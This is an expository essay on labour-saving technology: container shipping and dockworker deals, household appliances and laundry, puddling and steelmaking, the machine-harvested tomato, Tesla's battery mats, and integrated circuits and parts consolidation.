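Container services between the United States and Europe began in 1966, and containers then spread quickly. Bernhofen and colleagues estimate that they carried 20% of Britain's trade suitable for containers in 1967 and about 80% in 1973. The docks of London and Liverpool were badly placed for the new ships. *Off the Waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2017) describes major investments at Tilbury and Southampton and the rise of Felixstowe, which became Britain's largest container port within a few years. But unions kept container ships out of Tilbury from January 1968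 until April 1970.

Few people had expected this. In a 1964 study, the U.S. Department of Labor predicted relatively slow growth for containers and much better prospects for pallets. It reasoned, sensibly, that specialised ships were expensive, that conventional ships handled containers badly, and that on many routes the containers would have to come back empty. But pallets looked better largely because they fitted existing ships and piers, and within a few years shipping lines and ports were replacing both.

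### How the dockworkers shared the gains

By the late 1950s, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), the union on the Pacific coast, had decided that it could not stop new methods and should charge for them instead. In October 1960 it signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, which let employers introduce labour-saving machines and change how people worked in return for paying $27.5 million over five and a half years into a fund for registered longshoremen.

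Some of the savings came from ending rules that had created work. The minimum number of men in the hold fell from eight to four. The agreement also abolished a requirement that longshoremen set palletized cargo down on the dock and take the pallets apart or rebuild them on the way to or from the ship. It did not mention containers, but it made their introduction much easier. A 1966 contract provided another $34.5 million, including $13,000 for each man who retired at 62 or older after at least 25 years of service.

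On the East Coast, the International Longshoremen's Association resisted longer and won a different kind of protection. From 1966, its enrolled members in New York received pay for at least 1,400 hours a year whether or not there was work. According to Levinson, a tax on containers was still financing payments to New York longshoremen in 2005.

Bridgman, an economist at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, argues that such deals delayed the benefits to everyone else by about a decade. He found little-used official data on what Americans paid to ship their imports from 1965 to 1973. Freight costs fell from 10% of the value of the goods to 6.7%, but most of the drop happened between 1965 and 1966, before containers had spread. Freight costs hardly changed from 1967 to 1972, while containers were replacing loose cargo.

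His figures for New York suggest that much of the saving went into guaranteed income and other benefits for dockworkers. Between 1966 and 1975, the hours needed to handle a ton fell by 58%, and wages per ton, after inflation, fell by 45%. But total labour cost per ton fell by only 14%, because these payments rose so much. Shippers could not easily avoid the costs by using another port, since one union represented the workers along the whole coast. The payments shrank as the older men retired, and freight rates began to fall in the late 1970s.

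The Pacific coast fits this explanation less well. In Bridgman's own table, total labour cost per ton there fell by 37% between 1966 and 1970, about as much as expected from the rise in productivity. Keesling's figures show a 31% drop over the same years, even before adjusting for inflation. New York was the much larger port, so its deals mattered more for national freight rates, but they were not the only obstacle. Bridgman acknowledges that ports also had to pay for cranes and storage yards, shipping lines had to replace their fleets, and the oil shocks of the 1970s raised the cost of sailing.

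Freight rates also don't reflect everything customers gained. Containers cut the journey between Europe and Australia from 70 days to 34, and insurance on that route fell from £0.24 a ton to £0.04, partly because the goods were harder to steal. A bypass can therefore save a great deal of labour and improve the service years before it lowers the price.

### Jobs before and after

Longshoremen in Manhattan worked 1.4 million days in 1963–64 and 127,000 in 1975–76, a fall of 91%, according to INFORMS. The port as a whole lost a smaller share of its work because much of the traffic had moved across the harbour to New Jersey.

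The Pacific figures don't have this problem because they cover the entire coast. Longshore hours there fell from 23.8 million in 1960 to 12 million in 1977, while tonnage almost tripled. At the 1960 rate of work per ton, the 1977 cargo would have taken about 67 million hours. Because trade grew, total hours fell much less than hours per ton, and they were higher in 1966 than in 1960.

The number of dockworkers in Britain fell by more than 90% between 1961 and 2001. El-Sahli and Upward used census records to follow individual dockers in England and Wales over 40 years, and found that job guarantees kept many of them employed long after containers had taken over most of the trade. A 1972 agreement ruled out compulsory redundancy. If an employer went out of business, its dockers could refuse severance pay and take dock work elsewhere. The government abolished the job-guarantee scheme in 1989,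 and employers made more than 7,200 dockers redundant by 1992. Judged by employment alone, the container's effect on these men would therefore appear to have come about 20 years later than it did.

### What people still do

Dockworkers still lash containers to ships, and people still pack and empty many of the boxes by hand. The ILWU understood early on that packing and emptying might leave the docks permanently. In 1971 it demanded that its members handle all of Sea-Land's containers at any new or expanded freight stations, where workers pack and unpack part loads. This was one of four main issues in a strike that closed the West Coast's ports for 134 days. The settlement protected senior longshoremen's claims to container work and put a charge of one dollar a ton on container cargo loaded or unloaded within 50 miles of a port. The long dispute over freight stations suggests that containers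 had not simply eliminated the work of packing and unpacking cargo.

Similar disputes were still happening in 2012, when a few hundred office clerks went on strike at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and thousands of dockworkers refused to cross their picket lines. Levinson traces the conflict to tasks that had gone to computers or moved inland since the 1950s and that the union had been trying to keep.

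Not all cargo has moved into containers. In 2013, containers carried 53% of American and 40% of Turkish seaborne exports by value. Some goods, such as assembled cars and heavy machinery, do not fit in them, and others are cheaper to ship in bulk. Cosar and Demir find that the fixed costs of a shipment in Turkey were about 70% higher by container than by break-bulk, so small consignments over short distances often still travel loose.

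For full loads, the container therefore eliminated four of the six handlings on the simple route. For part loads, it mostly moved the work from ships to warehouses. How much labour it saved overall depends on the mix of full and part loads, which the dock productivity figures do not measure. With both kinds of load, dockworkers on container ships no longer had to fit a mixed cargo into an irregular hold, which had been the hardest part of the old job.

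Machines have made more progress with the remaining work than they did in the hold. By 2012, according to Levinson, a terminal could collect a container from storage and bring it alongside a ship without a worker at the controls. Robots can also unload trucks and containers. Stretch, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, lifts cardboard boxes with a suction gripper and puts them on a conveyor. Unlike the old gangs, it works on a level floor, between straight walls, and with packages of similar shape. A container full of sacks, furniture or loosely packed mixed goods gives a robot some of the trouble that general cargo gave engineers in 1932.

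## Household appliances and the work they left behind

Around 1900 most American households washed their clothes by hand, usually on Monday, and ironed them on Tuesday. Machines now do nearly all the heavy work, though differently from how people did it. Much of the labour saved came from pipes, wires and new fabrics rather than from the washing machine itself. Yet the average time spent on laundry was slightly longer in 1964 than in 1925.

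### A washday around 1900

*Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) reports that only 24% of American houses had running water in 1890, and that the average household carried about 9,000 gallons around the home each year. According to Digital History's *Housework in Late 19th Century America*, a single load of laundry used about 50 gallons, which weighs more than 400 pounds. Somebody had to fetch the water from a pump, well or stream, heat it over a wood or coal fire and empty the tubs afterwards. Winter made this harder. *Transcript of video presentation by Constance Carter*, from a talk for the Library of Congress, quotes the 1861 diary of a woman who melted snow because her cistern had frozen.

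The Square PHX's *Victorian Laundry Blog* (2022) summarises a household manual from about 1899 that told readers to start by sorting and mending the clothes and treating the stains. Housewives then soaked the clothes for a couple of hours or overnight, scrubbed the stained ones on a washboard and wrung them out before boiling the whites. They stirred the boiling clothes with a long pole, rinsed them twice, wrung them again and hung them on a line. Ironing took most of the next day because the heavy flatirons had to go back on the stove whenever they cooled.

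### What changed each step

Inventors had tried to mechanize laundry for decades. In *Less Work For Mother?*, published in Invention & Technology, the historian of technology Ruth Schwartz Cowan describes the early machines as mostly tubs with a hand crank that rubbed, pushed or twirled the clothes. They could wash four shirts at once, but somebody still had to fill and empty the tub, put each garment through a wringer and hang it up. By the 1920s manufacturers were mass-producing electric washers that connected to the household water supply. In 1938 Bendix introduced an automatic model, with timers to run the cycle and a drum that spun the water out of the clothes.

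None of these machines copies a person's hands. A person at a washboard looks for the dirty collar and rubs it. A washing machine's agitator, the rotating part in the middle of the tub, drives soapy water through the whole load, so the machine does not have to find the dirt or distinguish a shirt from a sheet.

| Step around 1900 | What changed it | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Carry water in and out | Pipes, pumps and drains | Automation |
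| Heat the water | A gas or electric water heater | Automation |
| Clear out the ashes | Gas or electric heat | Bypass, within the home |
| Scrub the clothes | An agitator or turning drum | Automation |
| Wring them out | A spinning drum | Automation |
| Hang them up to dry | A dryer | Automation |
| Iron them | An electric iron | Residual task, but quicker |
| Iron them | Fabrics that need no ironing | Bypass |
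| Sort, fold and put away | | Residual task |

Most of these changes were automation. When homes installed plumbing, pumps and pipes took over the housewife's task of carrying water. *Washing Day Reform*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the task as having disappeared, but the water still has to get from its source to the tub.

Ironing is the closest household parallel to the hamburger that nobody has to turn. Synthetic no-iron fabrics arrived in the early 1960s, and clothes made from them do not need pressing by a person or a machine. The textile industry thus removed the need for a robot that could iron a pleated skirt, but only for clothes made of the new fabrics.

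One field test gives a rough idea of how much equipment other than the washing machine contributed. In 1945–46 the federal agency that promoted rural electrification studied 12 farm wives and published detailed results for one of them, a Mrs. Verett. Before her house had electricity, she took about 4 hours to wash 38 pounds of laundry and another 4.5 hours to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, and a new water system with a heater, the same load took 41 minutes to wash and 1.75 hours to iron. The distance she walked to do the washing fell from 3,181 feet to 332.

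Greenwood and colleagues present this as a comparison with washing by hand, but they mention in a footnote that Mrs. Verett already had a gas-powered washing machine. The fall from 4 hours to 41 minutes therefore cannot be the result of replacing a washboard. Hot running water and the dryer must have saved much of the time, but the test changed everything at once, so it does not show how much each saved. Ironing's share of her work on a load rose from just over half to more than 70%.

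### Dishes and ice

A dishwasher also removes food without wiping. Rotating arms spray the dishes with detergent and water at roughly 45 to 75°C, and the machine then rinses and dries them. This method would scald a person's hands. It works because someone has first arranged the dishes in a rack where the jets can reach them, which is another case of simplifying the surroundings to suit a machine.

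Christine Frederick, who ran a household-efficiency laboratory on Long Island from 1912, divided dishwashing into scraping and stacking, washing, and drying and putting away. *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024) reports that she could save about 15 minutes per dinner without a dishwashing machine. She set the sink at a better height, made it deeper, put drainboards on its left and attached a rinsing hose to the hot tap. The dishwasher later took over the washing and drying, but people still scrape the plates, load the rack and put everything away.

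The refrigerator is a clearer case of bypass. An icebox kept food cold with a block of ice, which melted, so somebody had to keep delivering more. An electric refrigerator removes heat from the food itself, so the house no longer needs ice deliveries, and nobody had to invent a machine that could carry ice up the stairs.

Other deliveries ended around the same time for a different reason. As families bought cars, Cowan writes, grocers, bakers and milkmen found that they could stop delivering and let customers come to them. Somebody still had to bring the food home, so the work moved to the customers, though from the street the change would have looked much like the end of ice delivery. She cites a time-use expert who estimated in 1974 that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

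### Why housework took about as long as before

A 1920 *Ladies' Home Journal* article promised that appliances could save a family of four 18.5 hours of housework a week. Cowan's 1983 book, *More Work For Mother*, popularized the opposite finding. The earliest American time studies, from the first three decades of the 20th century, found that full-time housewives worked 50 to 60 hours a week, and studies half a century later found about the same. The early samples were small, and researchers disagreed about whether to count activities like taking children to a playground. Laundry took an average of 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

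Part of Cowan's explanation is that households washed far more laundry. Housewives began changing two sheets a week instead of one, and teenagers changed their underwear every day instead of every week. Cowan estimates that by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. If the weekly hours stayed about the same, the time per pound must have fallen by about 90%.

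Some of the extra washing came from abandoning an older labour-saving design. Men had worn detachable collars and cuffs, so a household could wash just the parts that got dirty. Once men gave these up, somebody had to wash and iron the whole shirt. People can evidently give up a bypass when automation makes the old task easy enough to put up with.

The other part of Cowan's explanation is that housewives took over work from other people. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of household servants fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million while the number of households grew from 20.3 million to 24.4 million, so the number of servants per thousand households fell from about 91 to 58. Many families, including some very poor ones, had also paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial steam laundry, which almost every urban neighbourhood had by the 1920s. The electric washer drove both out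 of business, because a family could buy the machine once and the housewife's labour was free. Washing that had been sent out was then done at home again. A time study of housewives would record this as extra work even if the total for everyone involved had fallen.

Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, finds these explanations persuasive but adds another. He argues that people came to see housework as a much better use of their time because they believed it kept their families alive. In the 1850s John Snow and William Budd showed that water transmitted cholera and typhoid, and a broad sanitary movement spread the idea that dirt caused disease.

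He puts this in a simple economic model, in which a housewife goes on working until one more hour of housework is worth the same to her as one more hour of leisure. In words, the condition is:

*(value of better health × effect of the hour on health × belief in that effect) + direct value of the hour = value of an hour of leisure*

Belief equals 1 if she understands the effect correctly, 0 if she knows of no effect, and more than 1 if she exaggerates it. If belief rises, housework becomes worth more than the leisure it displaces, so she does more of it. The direct value of unpleasant work is negative. A machine that makes washing less miserable brings this value closer to zero, so she again does more housework. In the model, an appliance can therefore lengthen the working week even if nobody's standards change.

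Mokyr's account fits the late nineteenth century well, when new ideas about disease were spreading and electric appliances were not yet available. It seems less useful for explaining why laundry loads were still growing in the 1960s, when mothers had known about germs for decades and washing had become much easier. He also concedes that a stronger belief in the health benefits of cleanliness is hard to distinguish from a stronger liking for cleanliness.

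Even the flat trend is disputed. Mokyr puts housework at about 52 hours a week at the start of the century, 56 in the late 1960s and 50 in 1987, and suggests reading the "more" in Cowan's title as "not less". But he notes that the economist Stanley Lebergott estimated a fall from 70 hours to 30 between 1900 and 1970, while another study found a drop of only 14% between the 1920s and the 1960s, about a third of it due to changes in who was counted.

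### Appliances and women's jobs

In the United States, the share of married women in the workforce rose from 24.8% in 1950 to 50.1% in 1980. Greenwood and colleagues estimated how much of the long rise in married women's employment over the twentieth century came from household technology. In their model, each family decides whether to buy appliances and whether the wife takes a job. They let the price of appliances fall at its historical rate and women's wages rise relative to men's. Married women's participation in the model rose by 51 percentage points, about as much as in reality. Falling appliance prices alone produced 28 of those points, and the narrower pay gap alone produced 10. The rest came from the two together, since more women take jobs in response to higher pay when housework takes less time.

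These estimates depend on an assumption that Cowan would dispute. In the main version of the model, each kind of equipment requires a fixed number of hours of housework, and modern equipment requires fewer. A family that buys a washing machine must therefore do less housework, and cannot use the time saved to wash ten times as many clothes. Another version lets families choose how much equipment and labour to use, and still attributes slightly more than half of the observed rise to appliances. This makes the result more credible, but the model still only simulates the effect appliances could have had and doesn't measure their actual effect.

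The historical figures for housework hours behind the argument are also uncertain. Greenwood and colleagues use Lebergott's figures for cooking, laundry and cleaning, which fall from 58 hours a week in the average household in 1900 to 18 in 1975. They also cite a survey in which wives with jobs did 20.2 hours of housework a week in 1976 and wives without jobs did 34. Both figures exceed the previous year's average of 18, so the two sources must measure different things. Adamopoulou and colleagues repeat the fall from 58 to 18 in their 2024 history, where they call household equipment "an engine of liberation", but they don't resolve the discrepancy.

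According to Mokyr, surveys that compare families at a single time find no significant link between owning labour-saving appliances and hours of housework, so they offer little support for either a large saving or a large increase in housework. The only good predictors of those hours are small children and whether the mother has a job, which suggests that women cut their housework because they went out to work, rather than the reverse.

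Cowan thinks that most married women took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances made this possible without ruining their health. She gives vaccines and antibiotics similar credit. A case of pneumonia could once mean six months of nursing at home, usually by the mother. Vaccines and antibiotics ended much of that work without automating it, because children did not fall ill or recovered within days.

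### Sorting, folding and putting away

A modern wash still starts with sorting, as it did in the manual from 1899. Mokyr describes the labour of using an automatic machine as some sorting and pushing a few buttons, until somebody has to fold the clean clothes and put them away. He wrote in 2000 that this last stage "has eluded mechanization so far". People also load the machine, treat stains and, if they have a separate dryer, move the wet clothes to it.

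Sorting, folding and putting away laundry all require somebody to deal with each item separately, whereas machines apply water, heat and spinning to a whole load at once, whatever is in it. Sorting requires recognising a red sock among white shirts. Folding requires finding the edges of a crumpled garment and bringing them together while the cloth keeps changing shape, which also makes sewing garments difficult for machines. Putting clothes away requires knowing whose they are and where they go. Similarly, a dishwasher's jets treat every plate alike, but somebody has to fit each one into the rack.

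Developers of home robots often demonstrate them folding laundry or loading a dishwasher, which is reasonable because these are the jobs that appliances left for people. A company's video shows that its robot succeeded at least once. To judge whether the robot could replace a person, a buyer would need to see it fold an ordinary mixed basket of laundry in an unfamiliar house. The buyer would also need to know how many garments it finished per hour, how many it dropped or gave up on, and how often a remote operator took over.

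A redesign could also make folding unnecessary, as no-iron fabrics did for ironing. Families already avoid some folding by keeping shirts on hangers and throwing socks loose into a drawer. But somebody has to hang each shirt, and a household that stored everything this way would need much more wardrobe space. After more than a century of improvements to washing machines, nobody has found a way to get a full basket of clean clothes ready for the drawer without handling each item separately.

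## Changing the product so that a difficult step disappears

Textile makers reduced ironing by developing no-iron fabrics rather than by changing the iron. Other industries removed much harder manual work by changing the metal, fruit or circuit that people worked on. Engineers usually also tried to build a machine for the old task, and some of these machines failed for years before anyone changed the product.

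### Stirring iron by hand

A blast furnace produces pig iron, which contains so much carbon that it is brittle. For most of the nineteenth century, ironworks turned pig iron into tough, workable wrought iron by puddling, in which a skilled man stirred the molten metal in a furnace until most of the carbon had gone. Henry Cort patented the process in 1783 and 1784, and by 1830 Joseph Hall had a much faster version in commercial use. *Puddling* (Flemings and Ragone, 2009) reconstructs Hall's process from eyewitness accounts and modern metallurgy.

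The puddler and his helper shovelled 500 to 600 pounds of pig iron into the furnace and melted it, which took about half an hour. The helper then stirred it together with a slag rich in iron oxide, which drew out much of the silicon and phosphorus. When the puddler saw the metal turn from reddish to bluish, he added more iron oxide and kept stirring. Oxygen from the slag combined with the carbon and escaped as gas, so the bath foamed and small flames broke out on its surface. Grains of solid iron began to form, and the puddler had to push them back under at once because the furnace flame would have burned them. Over the last six to eight minutes the charge thickened into a stiff paste. He divided it into three balls, and the two men took these to a machine that squeezed out much of the slag.

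The metal thickened as it lost carbon, because carbon lowers the melting point of iron. Even the later puddling furnaces reached only about 1,430 to 1,450°C, roughly 100 degrees too cool to melt pure iron, so the iron solidified while the puddler was still working it. A machine would have had to stir a liquid as it turned into a paste, while somebody adjusted the heat, air supply and slag. Puddlers judged all of this with their senses. Flemings and Ragone found no record of anyone measuring the metal's temperature during puddling, and smoke would have made that difficult with the instruments of the time.

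Ironmasters had good reason to want a machine that could do puddling, the work of refining pig iron into wrought iron. According to Kiel University's *Making Steel after 1870*, they could keep building bigger blast furnaces, but each puddling furnace produced at most 0.7 tons a day. A firm that wanted more wrought iron needed more puddling furnaces and more puddlers.

In 1868, at an ironworks in Cincinnati, Samuel Danks began testing a furnace that rotated to mix the iron. Grace's Guide's *Samuel Danks (b.1842)* reports that by 1870 the company had replaced all its hand furnaces with rotary ones, and that many other American firms copied it. Danks took the design to England in 1871, and the Iron and Steel Institute sent a delegation to America to investigate. But mechanical puddling did not displace the hand process. Men were still stirring iron by hand in the early twentieth century, and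 firms were still adding labour-saving devices to hand puddling until about 1925. It is hard to say how far the machine's flaws explain this, because cheap steel was spreading over the same decades and gave firms less reason to perfect the machine.

Henry Bessemer's process, announced in 1856, avoided the paste. He blew air through molten pig iron, which burned out the carbon and silicon and gave off enough heat to keep the metal liquid. A converter could eventually treat 15 tons at a time, about 50 times as much as a puddling furnace. The open-hearth furnace, which followed in the 1860s, recovered heat from its exhaust gases and so became hot enough to keep steel molten. With either method, workers could pour the finished metal into moulds.

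Bessemer's converter automated part of the puddler's job, since its blast of air mixed the metal and exposed it to oxygen. It also eliminated the need to gather the iron into balls and squeeze out the slag, steps that existed only because the old furnace was too cool.

British steel output did not overtake wrought iron until 1885, almost 30 years after Bessemer's announcement. Wrought-iron production in Britain and the United States peaked around 1890, then fell to about 15% of the two metals' combined output by the turn of the century. Phosphorus caused part of the delay. The early converters left it in the metal, where it made the steel brittle, so steelmakers needed ores with little phosphorus until Sidney Gilchrist Thomas developed a different furnace lining in the late 1870s. Puddling had removed phosphorus as well as carbon, so a description of the puddler's job as simply removing carbon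 would have left out something the new process also had to do.

Steel was also a different product, and some customers kept buying wrought iron for its real or supposed advantages, such as resistance to corrosion, even though in the mid-1920s it cost about 5 cents a pound in America and steel cost about 2. In 1920, James Aston of the A. M. Byers Company developed a way to make wrought iron without puddling. Workers poured liquid steel into cooler molten slag, where it quickly solidified into almost the same mixture of iron and slag that a puddler produced. A plant built in 1930 could make more than 1,000 tons a day this way.

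### Breeding a tomato for the machine

California's tomatoes ripened unevenly and bruised easily. Workers picked them by hand into wooden boxes that held about 50 pounds. The vines kept growing and setting new fruit, so crews commonly harvested the same field several times. *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California* (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010) estimates that picking 75 tons a day took 30 efficient workers. A machine that copied them would have had to find each ripe tomato among the leaves and remove it without damaging the fruit or the vine.

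In 1942, Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, set out to breed a compact tomato plant with firm fruit that all ripened at about the same time. If nearly all the fruit was ripe on one day, nobody would need to return to the field, so a harvester could destroy the vine. UC Davis' *Gordie C. Hanna* says that he kept the idea to himself at first. Few colleagues supported it when they heard about it, because they doubted it would work and worried about its effect on farm labour.

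Breeding such a plant took about 20 years. In 1948 Hanna released Red Top, a cross between a large-vined, pear-shaped variety and a compact one. Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry* describes it as very susceptible to a wilt disease, and the first varieties that resisted several diseases came only in 1958. The agricultural engineer Coby Lorenzen joined the project in 1949, according to UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors*, while a team at Michigan State University worked on its own harvester. UC Davis' *Remaking Tomatoes for Robotic Harvesters* reports that many attempts failed before Hanna and Lorenzen had a working machine in 1959. People called their fruit the "square tomato" because its blocky shape stopped it from rolling off the harvester.

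The machine was crude. According to a 2012 article on harvest mechanization in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, it cut the plants at soil level, lifted them and shook off the fruit. Twelve workers rode on board to remove green or blemished tomatoes and clods of dirt. Harvesting took 2.9 hours of labour per ton, 60% less than by hand. Miyao and Hartsough's figures imply fewer hours per ton for both methods but a similar saving, since a machine with just over a dozen sorters could harvest in ten hours what 30 pickers picked in a day.

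Hand pickers had chosen the ripe fruit as they picked. The harvester automated the picking but left people to do most of the choosing. Their work became easier, because the tomatoes came to them and they stood in the shade. Electronic sorters later took over much of the sorting by detecting dirt and fruit of the wrong colour. By 2010 a typical harvester had only two to four human sorters and averaged 25 tons an hour instead of 7.5, so sorting took at least 90% less labour per ton than on the first machines.

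The tomato harvester is mainly an example of simplifying the machine's surroundings. A machine still takes the fruit off the plant, but a breeder changed the plant to suit the machine. Growers completely eliminated only one part of the old work, the repeated harvests.

Growers adopted the harvester much faster than Hanna had bred the tomato. The bracero programme, which let Mexican guest workers take seasonal farm jobs, ended in 1964, and UC Davis says the industry had feared losing 80% of its cheap picking labour. Manufacturers sold 75 harvesters that year and 250 in 1965, enough for roughly a quarter of California's processing tomatoes. Within five years, machines were harvesting 95% of the crop. If Hanna had waited for the labour shortage before starting to breed the tomato, growers would have had neither the tomato nor the harvester when they needed them.

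Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated that the research brought gross social returns of around 1,000%, and that the return would still have been highly favourable after compensating the pickers for their lost wages. Nobody compensated them because, unlike the dockworkers, they had no organisation to demand it. Critics sued the University of California in 1979 for spending public money on the harvester (*Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, Choices). *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), from The Henry Ford, an American museum, also credits the machine with provoking a countermovement of small growers and supporters of local food.

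The new tomato suited buyers who made sauce or ketchup. Workers still pick fresh tomatoes by hand, and Choices' *Balancing the Scales* notes that the specialty crops that moved to mechanical harvesting were typically those grown for processing.

### Tesla's battery mats

Breeders and steelmakers had to find a replacement for the old product. Tesla once solved a similar problem by leaving a part out.

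On an earnings call in May 2018, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that the company had automated some "pretty silly things" at its factories. His example was a fibreglass mat on top of each battery pack. The transcript, *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (Tesla, 2018), describes a robot with a vision system that had to pick up the mat, place it and bond it. The robot often failed to pick up the mat or misplaced it, and the production line kept breaking down. *Elon Musk Was Weirder Than Usual on Tesla’s Earnings Call* (Korosec, 2018) quotes him as saying that human hands are much better at picking up pieces of fluff. Soft mats are hard for robots to handle for some of the same reasons as crumpled shirts.

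Tesla could have gone back to having people place the mats, which Musk said would have cost far less than the engineers who maintained the robot. But he also asked whether the car needed the mats. Tesla tested a car with and without them, found no difference in cabin noise, and concluded that they were unnecessary.

This is a chief executive's account of his own factory, and the only test he mentioned was for noise. Still, the story embarrassed the company, so he had little reason to invent it. He gave a second example on the same call. Tesla made a hole for a front motor in every battery pack, then covered it with a plate on cars without that motor. A pack designed for those cars would need neither the hole nor the plate.

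Musk later turned this experience into a general procedure. In Everyday Astronaut's *Starbase Tour and Interview with Elon Musk*, from 2021, he says that engineers should question the requirements, try to delete parts and steps, simplify what remains, speed it up, and only then automate. Hammer gave companies similar advice about paperwork in 1990. Musk thinks engineers are deleting too little if they don't end up putting back at least 10% of what they delete. The 10% is only a rule of thumb, but it allows for the fact that a part or step may do something nobody has noticed, as puddling did when it removed phosphorus.

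### From soldered wires to integrated circuits

In the 1940s, electronics workers mounted valves, resistors and other components on a frame and soldered wires between them one at a time. More components meant more joints, and a single bad joint could stop the equipment from working. The American computer ENIAC, finished in 1945, had about 18,000 valves and, by the usual estimate, 5 million hand-soldered joints.

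This work would have been difficult to automate because the components had different shapes and a machine would have had to guide flexible wires through a crowded frame without disturbing existing joints. Machines did better once engineers had made the wiring more regular. By the 1960s computer makers were using automatic equipment to wrap wires around rows of evenly spaced pins, though more complex computers still needed more wires.

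The printed circuit board replaced most of the loose wires in electronic devices with a pattern of copper on a flat sheet. Manufacturers could etch the whole pattern at once, however many connections it contained. In 1949 Moe Abramson and Stanislaus Danko of the US Army Signal Corps developed a way to solder all the components at once, by pushing their wires through holes in the board and dipping the board in molten solder. Workers still had to put each component in the right holes until machines were built to do that too.

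With the integrated circuit, manufacturers went further and made the components in a single piece of semiconductor. When Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, he still had to connect its parts by hand with fine wires. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to form the connections as metal lines on the chip's surface. Manufacturers no longer had to pick up, place and solder separate components inside the circuit. Noyce's design came 14 years after ENIAC, but chips took longer to become cheap and reliable enough for most equipment.

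Some of the work remained because chips still had to be connected to their packages and circuit boards. Making the chips also required a new industry with its own human tasks, many of which remain today.

### Measuring consolidation separately from automation

The integrated circuit is an example of *parts consolidation*, which means designing several components as one so that the steps that joined them are no longer needed. In *Not all technological change is equal*, Combemale, Whitefoot and colleagues (2021) measured how parts consolidation affects factory work and compared this with the effect of automation. Examples in an earlier version of the paper include an electronic circuit reduced from 120 parts to one, an aircraft fuel nozzle reduced from 18 to one, and a car body reduced from 250 to 62.

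Their own study covers an optoelectronic device, which uses light and electronics to send and receive information. Customers treat the competing designs as equivalent and choose mainly on price. Some firms make most of the components separately and then assemble them, while others make several components as a single part. Firms also differ in how much of the assembly they have automated.

The researchers collected data from four firms on five designs, which together accounted for 42 to 44% of the world's output of the device. They divided production into 481 steps and recorded how long each step took, what share of the pieces passed, and which workers, materials and machines it needed. They also rated how much dexterity, near vision and ability to operate and control equipment each step required, using a scale from 1 to 7 from a US Department of Labor survey. On the dexterity scale, putting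 coins in a parking meter rates 2 and assembling the inside of a small wristwatch rates 6. No step needed more than a 5 for any of these skills.

Simply comparing the firms would not have separated the two kinds of change, since a firm that merges parts may also automate more. The researchers therefore built a model of the whole process. In words, the model limits each step as follows:

*output of a step = the smallest of what its machines, its workers, its materials and the earlier steps allow*

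This is a weakest-link model of a single factory, because extra machines cannot make up for missing workers. Likewise, a worker who falls short on any required skill produces nothing, however good their other skills are.

With this model, the researchers could change the product design while holding automation constant, or the reverse. They compared four scenarios:

| Scenario | Consolidation of parts | Automation | Labour's share of production costs |
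|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | 44% |
| B1 | Medium | Low | 31% |
| B2 | Medium | High | 23% |
| C | High | High | 18% |

Comparing A with B1 isolates the effect of consolidation. The model factory needed 160 operators instead of 228 for the same output, 30% fewer, with no increase in automation. It had fewer assembly steps but more steps for fabrication (depositing and etching the materials) and testing.

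Comparing B1 with B2 isolates the effect of automation, which polarized the demand for skill. The number of medium-skill jobs fell sharply, while high-skill jobs fell only slightly and low-skill jobs stayed about the same. Machines took over fairly simple assembly work, such as picking up and placing components. People kept the difficult jobs, including attaching optical fibres, and gained some easy ones, such as loading and unloading the machines.

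Consolidation had the opposite effect and moved jobs towards the middle of the skill range. The paper attributes this partly to merging low- and high-skill tasks into single steps that need medium skill. But it also defines the skill a job needs as that of its hardest task, so merging an easy task with a hard one should produce a high-skill job. Jobs moved towards the middle instead because consolidation eliminated many of the hardest tasks, such as positioning awkwardly shaped parts for assembly. The easy tasks that remained became part of longer steps, which needed more skill than the easy tasks alone.

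A mistake in one of these longer steps also wastes more, because it can ruin several functions of the device at once. Suppose a device needs ten components, each with a 2% chance of being faulty. If the firm makes them separately, it can test them and throw away only the faulty 2%. If it makes all ten as one piece and the chances of a fault stay the same, about 18% of the pieces will contain at least one fault, and scrapping a piece wastes ten components' worth of work. Consolidation is profitable only if it saves more in assembly than it loses in scrap, or if the firm gets better at avoiding faults.

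Because the study examines individual steps, it can detect changes that industry-wide statistics would hide. Between A and B2, for example, the two effects on medium-skill work partly cancel out. But the results come from a model of one product. Nobody was yet selling the highly consolidated design in scenario C, and the researchers modeled it by adapting an older description of the process. They also counted only the factory's operators, for a fixed level of output. The figures therefore leave out people who design the components or repair the machines, and do not predict how many jobs the industry will have.

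Consolidation was not clearly cheaper either. The ranges of possible costs overlapped across the scenarios, and no design had a decisive advantage even at high volumes. A firm can automate one step at a time and see how well each works, but to merge parts it has to change the design and several production steps together, and pay for everything at once. Changing the product is therefore harder to start than ordinary automation, even when it would save as much labour.

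### Why a merged step can be harder to automate

Combemale and colleagues explain many of their results by how easily a firm can separate tasks and give them to different workers or machines. If a worker picks up a component, glues it down and inspects it, the firm can buy a machine that does only the gluing and leave the rest to the worker. When the tasks cannot be separated, a machine has to do all of them before it can replace anybody.

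In the factories studied, for example, a worker attaching an optical fibre has to align it in several ways and control the force on it at the same time. A machine that could align the fibre but not control the force would be no use, because there is no point at which a person could take over. Merging parts can create such steps from tasks that used to be separate.

In *How It's Made*, Combemale, Ales and colleagues (2021) develop this into a general theory. They treat people as generalists who tire at high speed, and machines as specialists that handle speed better. As a step includes more tasks, the cost of a machine that can do it rises faster than the cost of a worker with enough skill. Idle machines are also harder to move to other work than idle workers.

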